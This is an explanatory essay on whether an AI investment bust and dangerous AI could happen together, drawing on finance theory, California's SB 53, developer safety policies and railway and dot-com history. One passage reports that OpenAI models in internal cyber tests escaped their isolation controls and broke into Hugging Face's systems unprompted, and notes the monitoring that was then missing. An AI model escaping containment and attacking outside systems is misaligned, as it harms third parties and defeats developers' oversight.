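# Can an AI investment bust and dangerous AI happen together?

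## What counts as an AI investment bust, and what as dangerous AI?

An AI investment bust is a large and lasting fall in the prices of AI assets, in the financing available to AI companies, or in what companies spend on AI. Dangerous AI is AI that can contribute to mass harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts outside human control. Investors have invested heavily in AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related capital spending will be about $765 billion in 2026 and rise to about $1.6 trillion in 2031.

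Whether an AI investment bust and dangerous AI can happen together depends first on what each term covers, and people use both loosely. Many people treat the two as incompatible forecasts. They reason that if AI is a bubble, the technology must be weaker than its sellers claim and therefore no cause for worry, and that if it is strong enough to be dangerous, it must also be strong enough to be profitable.

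### Three kinds of bust

A bubble is different from a bust. Wang and Chen write the price of an asset as P = F + B, where F is the value today of the cash the asset will bring in, discounted for time and risk, and B, the bubble, is the rest of the price. A bubble can last without anyone being foolish. In the simplest version of the theory, investors who want a return of 10% a year will hold an overpriced share as long as they expect the overpriced part to grow by 10% a year. So even if AI is a bubble, that doesn't tell us when prices will fall. Prices can also fall without a bubble, if bad news lowers F.

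An AI investment bust can mean any of three events. A price fall is a drop in the market value of AI companies, whether or not anyone spends less. A financing freeze happens when lenders and investors refuse AI companies new money or charge more for it than most can pay. A spending cut is a fall in what companies spend on chips, data centres and AI research.

Suppose an AI company has $30 billion in the bank, $10 billion a year in revenue and $20 billion a year in costs, mostly for computing power. Its shares lose half their value in a month. This price fall leaves its bank balance unchanged and its machines running, and lenders may well keep lending at a somewhat higher rate. Now suppose lenders and investors refuse it new money. The company loses $10 billion a year, so it can keep up its spending for three years. It cuts spending only when the cash runs low or when managers decide to make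 it last. A spending cut can also come first. Managers might halve a chip order because there are too few customers, and relieved shareholders might bid up the share price.

Of the three, only the spending cut directly takes computing power away from AI research. A fall in share prices acts indirectly, because a company whose share price has halved must sell twice as many shares to raise the same sum.

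A bust can also hit one part of the industry and spare another. Wang and Chen argue for assessing chips, cloud services, data centres, model developers and applications separately. As of May 2026, they saw bubble-like pricing in privately held model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, but much firmer support for the pricing of the largest listed infrastructure suppliers. They based this on a review of published figures and a proposed set of tests, so it is more a judgement than a measurement. The collapse of a few hundred application start-ups would be a bust for their investors, but it might not affect the training of the most capable models.

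### How money becomes capability

Much of the money that investors and lenders put into AI through shares, loans and bonds goes to companies that own data centres, which spend it on specialised chips, buildings, power and cooling. Some are hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google). Others are neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, which borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Nvidia, the main seller of the chips, took in $75.2 billion from data-centre customers in the first quarter of its fiscal year 2027, according to Wang and Chen.

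Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are at the far end of the chain. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts their number at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They use computing power, or compute, mainly to train new models, run smaller experiments to find out which methods work, and serve finished models to customers, whose fees flow back up the chain.

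A financing freeze would hurt some of these companies much more than others. Hyperscalers can pay for data centres with profits from their other businesses, and Google DeepMind can draw on Google's profits. Neoclouds have no such profits to draw on. OpenAI and Anthropic have fast-growing revenue but no older business to fund them, so they depend on investors to cover any costs that their revenue doesn't.

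Even the rich companies have begun to borrow. By June 2025, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were putting a record 60% of their operating cash flow into capital spending, according to *When it all comes crashing down*, a late-2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Meta then sold $30 billion of bonds and raised another $30 billion through a joint venture that kept the debt off its balance sheet. Spending 60% still leaves two-fifths of the cash, so a funding freeze would strain a company in that position but not force it to stop building. The figure therefore doesn't support the article's claim that spending has outrun what even the largest companies can afford. The article gives a better reason for worry in circular financing, such as Nvidia's 2025 plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI planned to buy more Nvidia chips. When a supplier funds its own customer,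 trouble at either company quickly spreads to the other.

Models become more capable mainly through more compute and algorithmic progress, which means improvements in method that give the same capability for less computing power. The two gains multiply. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, gives an example. If, over some period, developers use 3 times as much compute and their methods become 3 times as efficient, the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9. Over two such periods, it is 9 × 9 = 81.

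The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a bust could do. If each of those threefold gains takes a year, and compute then stops growing while methods keep improving at the same pace, the effective scaleup drops from ninefold to threefold a year. Progress continues at half speed, with developers needing two years for what used to take one. The threefold figures are only illustrative, and assuming that methods would keep their pace is optimistic, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute.

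Effective scaleup measures the inputs to a model. To measure what a model can do, researchers often use its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For example, a model with a time horizon of two hours at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. The same model has a shorter time horizon at a higher required success rate.

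### What makes an AI system dangerous

Whether an AI system is dangerous depends on what it can do, not on its price or its maker's profits. A model that loses money on every customer could still help somebody make a weapon. Three abilities appear repeatedly in laws and company policies: helping with biological or similar weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and acting outside the control of the people responsible for the system.

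California's legislators turned these into a legal threshold in SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. Its text appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere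 in much the same form.

The law applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is a weak point when considering a bust, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The legislators recognized this and wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

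The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 sets its thresholds by what AI systems can do. One threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers systems that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Another covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage making a later global catastrophe much more likely.

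The last line is for automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of improving AI. Anthropic treats it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Automated research harms nobody by itself, but it is on the list because it could bring the other abilities very quickly. It also matters here because it could keep progress going with less new money. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared this threshold met, based on the models it expects and its overall pace. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model at the time, met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

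The threshold for catastrophic harm varies widely. California sets it at harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic has in mind existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. People who agree on every fact about the models can therefore still disagree about whether dangerous AI is near.

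### Building it, releasing it, and harm

A developer may build a dangerous system and never release it, or release it without causing a catastrophe. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, copying or modification, except when the third party is an outside tester. OpenAI's framework also distinguishes development from release, requiring safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level of ability and during development for one at the "Critical" level, whether or not a release is planned.

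In 2026, OpenAI's Astra became the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had crossed the line for cyberattack. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and in an operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI has a commercial reason to advertise its models' strength, but the attacks worked, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The release began on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and came in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers.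 In OpenAI's tests with adversarial prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI had other safeguards against the requests that Astra did not refuse.

On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

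But models can cause harm before they are released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its own models, during internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. The damage was far below California's threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring it now requires for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need, so safety draws on the same compute budget that a bust would squeeze.

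### Four combinations

With both terms fixed, there are four possible outcomes for the next few years.

| | Dangerous AI | No dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Bust** | Expected by people who think the technology is real and the price too high | Expected by people who think AI is overrated |
| **No bust** | Expected by developers who warn of the risks and plan to keep growing | Expected by people who see AI as a sound but ordinary industrial technology |

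The Bulletin article belongs at the top right. In it, the journalist Jeremy Hsu argues that marketing has vastly exaggerated what AI can do and that a crash will follow. Most of Hsu's evidence concerns returns to business, and the article appeared before any OpenAI model had reached the Critical level.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fits best at the bottom left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control as risks whose size depends on how developers build and test their systems. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, which suggests it did not expect investors to pull out.

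The other two cells have fewer declared supporters. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by Hsu, comes closest to the bottom right with a view of China that concerns economics rather than catastrophe. Lee says Chinese policy treats AI much as earlier governments treated electrification, as something to build into factories and logistics, so the country is less exposed to a crash and less focused on frontier models.

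Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is the most interesting candidate for the top left cell. Hsu lists him among the executives who have acknowledged an AI bubble, and his company has since declared one of its own models Critical. Altman may not accept this placement, because he can acknowledge a bubble without predicting a bust. Wang and Chen supply the premise this cell requires, that a technology can transform the economy and still be badly overpriced while people are building it. Their example is the internet companies of the late 1990s.

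For cyberattack, the case in the left-hand column no longer rests only on forecasts. Anyone who favors the right-hand column has to argue that Astra's safeguards will hold, or that this kind of cyber ability will not lead to mass harm. The biological and loss-of-control routes are less settled.

"Together" means within a few years of each other, in either order, even if neither event causes the other. A spending cut in 2027 and a system in 2029 that can help a novice make a biological weapon would count, but not if the first such system appeared in 2045. Dangerous AI begins when a system with such an ability first exists, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

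## Would a bust show that AI is too weak to be dangerous?

Investors have paid for abilities that AI companies have promised but not yet delivered. People who think a bust and dangerous AI can't happen together usually argue that if investors give up, it will be because those abilities never came, and that an AI that can't do an office job reliably won't help anyone design a pathogen.

### From share prices to capability

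Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The price of an AI company rests on the profits that investors expect from it.
2. Those profits depend on future AI systems being far more capable than today's.
3. A large and lasting fall in prices would therefore mean that such systems aren't coming.
4. Mass harm would take the same systems, because the abilities that make AI dangerous also make it valuable.

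American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) defends the second step. It argues that users won't supply the revenue the industry forecasts unless they become hugely more productive with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Without those gains, the boom will "inevitably collapse". In a 2025 working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm linked the technical and financial claims more closely, arguing that LLMs had already peaked, that more chips and data centres would bring rapidly shrinking returns, and that a speculative bubble was about to burst.

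There are also good reasons to accept the fourth step. A system that could do the work of a weapons programme's best virologist could do the same work for a drug company, and drug companies pay well. If prices fell across chips, data centres and model developers at the same time and stayed low for years, that would reflect the judgement of many people with their own money at stake.

Two recent critics argue that the bubble is the real threat and that talk of catastrophe is a distraction. One is Roger McNamee, a former investor in Google and Facebook. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026), he accuses AI companies of talking about extinction to make their technology seem inevitable and to avoid blame for the harm it already does. He sees no sign that business customers pay more for AI than it costs to supply. He also thinks LLMs may be a dead end, because they work by probability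 and will always make some errors.

McNamee lists the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models among present harms and blames it on negligence and possibly incompetence. He may be right about OpenAI, but the models had to be quite capable to break in. Although the incident came nowhere near mass harm, the models were acting outside OpenAI's control.

The other critic is Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he expects a crisis caused by people overestimating AI. The eight most valuable US companies, all heavily exposed to AI, make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500 share index, so a crash would reach ordinary savers. Scherer argues that errors are built into LLMs because they predict plausible text without regard to truth, and that linking models together into agents tends to repeat the errors. He cites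 a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers by 19% while the programmers believed they had sped up by about as much.

This evidence is about usefulness at work, and some of it is old for such a fast-moving field. Storm's claim of a peak also looks wrong now, because OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical level for cyberattack the following year.

Errors also matter less for some kinds of harm than for most kinds of business. Few companies would pay for a product that fails nine times in ten. But if a model succeeds in one of every ten attempts to break into a computer system, an attacker who runs it 30 times has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of getting in at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker can also see immediately which attempt worked. Errors matter more in biology, where a wrong instruction may waste weeks in a laboratory and the person following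 it may never learn what went wrong. So the fourth step is weaker for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

Both critics reason from weak AI to a bust, but they allow that a bust could come even if AI isn't weak. McNamee says the industry's past choices have put financial success out of reach, however good the products are. Scherer says the risk of a crash is high even if AI proves transformative in the long run. A stall in AI may well make investment collapse, but investment could also collapse for other reasons, so a collapse alone doesn't show that AI has stalled. To infer weak AI from a bust, someone has to show that the other causes are unlikely.

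### Capable AI that loses money

In August 2025, Sam Altman told journalists that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but also called AI "the most important thing to happen in a very long time". In Transformer's *Bubbles can still change the world*, Shakeel Hashim argued that both could be true. He distinguished bubbles in useless things, such as 17th-century tulips, from bubbles in technologies that go on to change society, such as canals and railways. He put AI in the second group because customers badly wanted the product and the models kept improving. He said he would change his mind if the technology slowed down, so his test is technical progress rather than share prices.

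Altman's opinion is weak evidence, because he runs a frontier developer and gains if investors think the wasted money is going to other companies. But capable AI could disappoint its investors in at least three ways.

The first is competition. Fortune (2026) reported an argument by Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, that AI companies are all building more or less the same product. He thinks this leads to price wars, high running costs and thin or even negative margins. Marcus is a long-standing sceptic who also thinks the models are too error-prone, but his point about price wars would apply even to excellent models. Suppose an AI does a piece of legal work worth $1,000 to a law firm, and running the model costs $50. A single seller could charge several hundred dollars. Five sellers with near-identical models will undercut one another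 until the price is not far above $50, which leaves little to pay for training the next model. The law firm keeps most of the value, and the lower price doesn't make the AI any less capable.

McNamee made a similar point a year before his essay on existential risk. *Longtime Investor Warns the AI Industry Is Set to Collapse* by Wilkins quotes a passage in which McNamee wrote that each big technology company needs a global monopoly in AI to sustain its market value, and that they won't all get one. *AI investors are in for a rude awakening*, an extract from the same essay, adds that many or most of the current companies are bound to fail "even if the technology delivers on its promise", which comes close to flatly denying the third step.

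Capable AI can also earn money too late to prevent a bust. Scherer points out that many data centres run on loans that fall due within the next few years, so a crash becomes more likely even if an AI revolution is only slower than markets expect. For example, a company might borrow $10 billion at the end of 2026 to build a data centre, with the full amount due at the end of 2029. If it earns $1 billion a year after interest and running costs until then, and $4 billion a year from 2030 as more customers arrive, it will have $3 billion when the loan falls due. It will be $7 billion short, although less than two more years of income would cover the gap. The company will do very well if lenders extend the loan, but otherwise it will fail and somebody else will buy a working data centre at a discount.

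Finally, prices can fall when a technology succeeds. Economists often value a growing company as D / (r − g), where D is next year's payout to shareholders, r is the yearly return they require and g is the yearly rate at which the payout grows forever. With a payout of $1, a required return of 10% and growth of 5%, a share is worth $20. Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, and nobody knows which. The share is worth $12.50 in the first case and $50 in the second, for an average of $31.25. Expected growth is still 5%, but the uncertainty alone has raised the price by more than half. If investors later learn that growth will be 5%, the price falls 36% to $20, even though there has been no bad news about the technology.

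Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this reasoning, which comes from the economists Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, to AI. It predicts that the ratio of AI companies' share prices to their earnings will fall as AI's economic significance becomes clearer. The ratio could fall without a bust if earnings grow fast enough to keep prices up.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, by Pástor and Veronesi, adds a second effect. While a new technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, so investors ask for little extra return to bear the risk. Once the whole economy is about to adopt it, a disappointment would reduce everyone's wealth at once, so investors ask for more. If the required return in the example rises from 10% to 12%, the $20 share falls to about $14.30. According to an earlier version of the paper, when people do end up adopting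 a technology, share prices run up and then fall as adoption becomes more likely. Pástor and Veronesi found that such bubbles are visible only afterwards, so no one can use the theory during a price fall to tell whether AI is succeeding or failing, but it does mean that a fall alone is poor evidence of failure.

### What investors in AI are actually buying

*Bubble Politics*, an August 2025 essay by Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who writes about the politics of AI, makes the fullest case that the two questions are separate. Leicht accepts that AI has attracted a good deal of "dumb money" on top of sensible spending. But he also expects AI to change the world soon, and gives reasons why a bust would not be evidence against that.

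Leicht points out that nobody can invest directly in AI being important. Investors can only buy things that loosely follow its importance, such as chips, data centres or shares in companies that use AI, and some of these follow it badly. For example, he thinks investors underreacted when OpenAI introduced its "reasoning" models, which use more computing power to work through a problem before answering, and then overreacted to R1, a rival model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If investors misjudged the importance of advances that anyone could try out, share prices are unlikely to be a good guide to systems that don't exist yet.

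Leicht then points out that many AI investments can't all succeed. Either a few countries will run AI for the whole world in huge data centres, or each country will want its own. Investors have backed both the Gulf states' plans to serve the world and smaller powers' plans to be self-sufficient. Similarly, if the companies that train models keep most of the revenue, the "wrapper" companies that build products on top of other companies' models will suffer, and vice versa. As the outcomes become clear, investors will dump the losing bets.

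This part of the argument also has to assume that investors were too confident in each future. Suppose the "few countries" data centres and the "every country" data centres will each be worth $100 billion if their future arrives and nothing otherwise, and each future has a 50% chance. Properly priced, each group is worth $50 billion today. When investors learn which future is coming, one group doubles in value, the other falls to zero, and the total stays at $100 billion. Many investors lose everything, but there is no overall bust. If overconfident investors had instead paid, say, $80 billion for each group, the total would fall from $160 billion to $100 billion, a drop of 37.5%. Leicht does claim that the market was pricing in both futures at once, but he offers no figures for this, and he admits that the money might move from losing AI companies to winning ones.

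AI companies also depend on governments for building permits, electricity, favourable copyright rules and large contracts, so their value can fall when politicians lose interest. Leicht imagined officials in Washington deciding that AI had been overhyped, and this scaring investors.

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026 after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described voters of all parties as wary of AI and unhappy about their power bills. Leicht was right that AI prices depend on politics, but these voters weren't complaining that AI didn't work. AP also noted that over the long term share prices depend much more on profits and interest rates than on who holds power in Washington.

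Leicht's last reason is that AI looks like a bubble, whether or not it is one. Investors who have heard the comparison with earlier crashes may sell early to protect their gains, and so help cause the fall they feared. Leicht thinks Altman said investors were overexcited so that he could point to the remark when prices fall.

Leicht concludes that AI progress would continue through a bust, because the largest developers don't depend on any one version of the future and most of their computing power for the next few years is already funded. He accepts that their valuations would fall and that computing power and talent would be somewhat harder for them to get. His conclusion that progress would continue is more doubtful than his claim that a bust is weak evidence about what AI can do. He could be right about the evidence and still underestimate how much a bust would slow developers down. His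 main worry was about policy. He feared that a bust would discredit people who had warned that AI was advancing quickly.

### How far a bust should shift an estimate

A bust would still be some evidence that AI has stalled, because a stall would make a bust more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a bust should raise the estimated probability of a stall.

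A technical plateau is a period of several years in which more money and research bring little extra capability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts with a 20% chance of a plateau, and thinks a bust has an 80% chance of happening if there is a plateau and a 30% chance if there isn't. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 200 have a plateau, and 160 of those have a bust. The other 800 have no plateau, and 240 of those have a bust. So 160 of the 400 futures with a bust, or 40%, have a plateau. In this example, a bust doubles the estimated chance of a plateau, but it is still more likely than not that AI has kept improving.

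The cause of the bust also matters, because interest rates can bring prices down without any news about AI. In the share-price formula above, raising the required return from 10% to 11% cuts a $20 share to about $16.70 if expected growth stays the same. This is plausible, because AP reported that AI shares had been swinging for months on worries about borrowing costs, and that the yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5.3% in October 2026. Suppose a rate shock has a 10% chance of setting off a bust whether or not there is a plateau, and that these busts are part of the totals above.

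| What happens | Futures with a plateau (of 200) | Futures without one (of 800) | Chance of a plateau, given this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bust set off by a rate shock | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Bust set off by anything else | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| Any bust | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| No bust | 40 | 560 | 7% |

A bust caused by an interest rate shock leaves the estimated chance of a plateau at 20%, assuming that such a bust is equally likely with or without a plateau. That assumption is a little too simple, because companies with stalled products would probably cope worse with expensive loans. If the chance of such a bust were 15% with a plateau and 10% without one, the estimate would rise to 27%.

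The most important number in the example is the 30% chance of a bust if AI doesn't plateau. Someone who puts that chance at 5% should raise their probability of a plateau from 20% to 80% after a bust, and someone who puts it at zero should become certain of a plateau. Anyone who says a bust and dangerous AI are incompatible is in effect saying that this chance is close to zero. Price wars, early loan repayments, overconfident bets and dependence on politicians are reasons to think it is higher.

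The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site where many people take the risks of advanced AI seriously. In 2025, its users debated whether a bust should change anyone's mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The user who raised the question expected a bust because each tenfold increase in compute was harder to pay for and less useful than the last.

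One respondent separated two effects of a bust. It could delay AGI by cutting funding for research, even if everyone had been right about how close AGI was. It could also be evidence that AGI is further away, since high investment suggests that investors expect results. If the cause of the bust was unclear, the respondent would change their estimate only slightly in light of that evidence, because a trade dispute over rare earths or trouble at a chip factory in Taiwan could also set one off. They trusted direct evidence about what models can do more than they trusted the market. They added that anyone who would push back their AGI forecast after a collapse should bring it forward after a boom. Likewise, in the last row of the table, the absence of a bust lowers the chance of a plateau from 20% to 7%.

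A commenter on a related post on the same forum, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, questioned whether share prices are good evidence about AGI, since models that made most office workers much more productive could justify high valuations without being able to replace those workers. If so, a fall in prices might only mean that the hoped-for productivity gains had not arrived.

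The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of bust. People who buy and sell shares see only what AI companies make public, while managers at a frontier developer also see internal experimental results and unreleased models. If several developers with plenty of cash chose to cut their research spending, that would be much stronger evidence of a plateau than a fall in share prices. A cut that lenders forced on them would be much weaker evidence.

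Even a confirmed plateau would not show that AI is harmless, because models would keep the capabilities they already had. If progress had stopped the day after OpenAI declared Astra Critical, the model would still have been able to find and exploit unknown flaws. A plateau would be more reassuring about biological weapons and loss of control, where the present evidence is less settled. A bust can lower the odds that AI gains new abilities, but tests are a much better guide to the abilities it already has.

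### Does rapid progress rule out a bust?

An impressive new model also doesn't prove that there is no bubble, though some people treat every one as proof. In the illustrative example, learning for certain that there is no plateau lowers the chance of a bust only from 40% to 30%. American Affairs argues that the boom needs huge gains in capability to survive, but even if that is right, such gains might not be enough.

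AI share prices can crash even while AI is improving quickly, if investors expected it to improve faster. If a company's share price assumes that profits will grow tenfold in five years and they grow only sixfold, its shares may fall by 40%. In *Revisiting the AI Bubble*, Miessler (2025) expects something like this across the industry. Miessler predicts both AI that can replace a human knowledge worker by 2028 and "a massive crash", with perhaps 20% of AI investors and companies doing spectacularly well while the rest lose out. These forecasts are compatible, and Miessler thinks the bubble is worse because the potential gains are real. However, the 20% is a guess, and the essay offers little evidence for its dates.

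Progress can also hurt some AI investments directly. Algorithmic progress reduces the need for chips, which may be bad for a company that has borrowed to buy them, unless cheaper AI attracts enough new customers to keep the chips in use. Investors worried about this after DeepSeek released R1, which seemed to match leading models at a much lower cost.

Visibly dangerous AI may also frighten investors, or lead governments and developers to slow its development. On 14 September 2026 the Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 1% after AI executives called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). That is a small fall, and the cause of any one day's move is partly guesswork. A serious attack using AI could have a much larger effect if governments responded by halting data centre construction. Prices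 would then fall because AI had turned out to be dangerous, so the bust would not show that AI was weak.

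## What happened to earlier technologies when investors withdrew?

Investors have lost faith in new technologies before. People who argue about AI most often cite British railways in the 1840s, internet and telecoms companies after 2000, and AI research, which lost much of its funding in the late 1980s and, by some accounts, in the 1970s too. For each, we can compare the fall in funding with what happened to the technology over the following years.

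### British railways after 1845

In the early 1840s a few British railways earned profits of 10% a year, while government bonds paid about 3%. Investors rushed to fund more lines. Companies needed Parliament's approval to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 2,700 miles of railway in 1845 and another 4,538 in 1846, when the country had only about 3,000 miles in service.

The new lines disappointed almost everyone who paid for them. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, found in *The Railway Mania* (2012) that they cost 50% to 100% more than the roughly £20,000 a mile that promoters had promised, and mostly took in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year instead of £2,000. He cites a share index that fell 64%, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849.

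Spending at first went the other way, as the yearly figures in Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) show.

| Year | Investment in railways (£ million) | Miles in service | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 6,032 | 1,890 |
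| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 1,918 |
| 1855 | 11.3 | 8,280 | 2,476 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 10,433 | 2,530 |

Share prices peaked in 1845, but spending fell only after 1847. The network grew fastest in 1848, when it added 1,400 miles.

Part of the delay came from the way companies raised money. In *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (2012), Odlyzko explains that shareholders first paid only a small deposit, perhaps £1 on a £20 share, and the company called for the rest as building went on. The other reason was that a half-built railway earned nothing. Nobody would start a line that would cost £2 million and earn only £40,000 a year, or 2%. But if the company has already spent £1.5 million, spending the last £500,000 brings in the whole £40,000 a year, a return of 8%, so the owners do better to finish.

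The crash still badly hurt railway building. By the early 1850s, companies had completed only about half of the 8,000 miles that Parliament approved during the mania, and Parliament approved just 8 miles in 1850. The network's growth slowed from about 840 miles a year between 1845 and 1850 to about 380 a year over the next decade. But people kept using the railways more, and total revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850 and again by 1860.

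An earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, is even stronger evidence that a fall in share prices doesn't mean a technology has failed. Share prices collapsed then too, but according to Odlyzko, investors who held on until 1843 or 1844 earned more than they would have from government bonds.

Not all historians think the public got a good deal from the railway bubble of the 1840s. In Harford's *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025), William Quinn, who co-wrote a history of financial bubbles, says that funding the railways this way left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. He adds that banks mostly stayed out of the bubble, which limited the harm to the rest of the economy. The economy has much less of that protection from an AI bust, since neoclouds and even some of the richest technology companies now borrow to fund construction.

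### The internet after 2000

Internet and telecoms shares fell more steeply than railway shares had. *Caution and Opportunity* (Wu, 2025) reports that the Nasdaq fell 76% between March 2000 and 2002, and that more than half of listed internet companies went bankrupt or disappeared. *The Great Telecom Implosion* (Starr, 2002) counts 23 bankrupt telecoms companies, including WorldCom, whose bankruptcy was then the largest in American history. An index of communications technology shares lost 86%.

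Meanwhile, internet traffic kept doubling every year, as it had before the crash. Odlyzko (2002), in *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*, estimated that the main long-distance links in the United States carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000 and 40,000 to 70,000 a year later. By the end of 2002 the range was 80,000 to 140,000, according to figures from the Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies reproduced in *Internet traffic*. The number of computers connected to the internet also grew, from about 110 million in January 2001 to 162 million in July 2002. Odlyzko concluded that spending was not growing even though the internet was growing vigorously.

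Traffic growth later slowed from about 54% a year between 2002 and 2006 to about 43% a year between 2006 and 2011, using the midpoint of each range. The crash may have contributed, but growth would probably have slowed anyway because the network already reached most offices and many homes. Traffic in 2011 was still more than 100 times its 2000 level.

A bankrupt telecoms company's cables still work, and its creditors usually want the customers to keep paying. Nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, Michael Powell, the chief US telecoms regulator, told senators he saw no crisis in services, the Associated Press reported.

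The boom had also left far more capacity than anyone needed. Odlyzko (2002), in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, estimated that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the total length of long-distance fibre 5-fold, while better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much data. Total capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while traffic grew about 17-fold. By October 2002, total traffic on the main US links averaged about 300 gigabits a second, while a single fibre with the best equipment could carry 800.

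Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that companies overbuilt so heavily because new technology and new regulation had made demand very hard to forecast. Odlyzko blames business plans that ignored the traffic figures. Newcomers could later buy the surplus fibre cheaply. Wu credits the surplus with lowering the cost of internet access and preparing the way for the digital economy, but doesn't estimate how much of that would have happened without it.

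Investors' losses were linked to customers' gains. The economist William Nordhaus, whose work Harford describes, estimated that US companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with the rest going mostly to consumers. Price wars between AI companies would similarly pass most of the gains from AI to consumers.

### The AI winters

An "AI winter" is a period when funders lose interest in AI. Many histories describe one from 1974 to 1980 and another that began in the late 1980s. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the first in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM.

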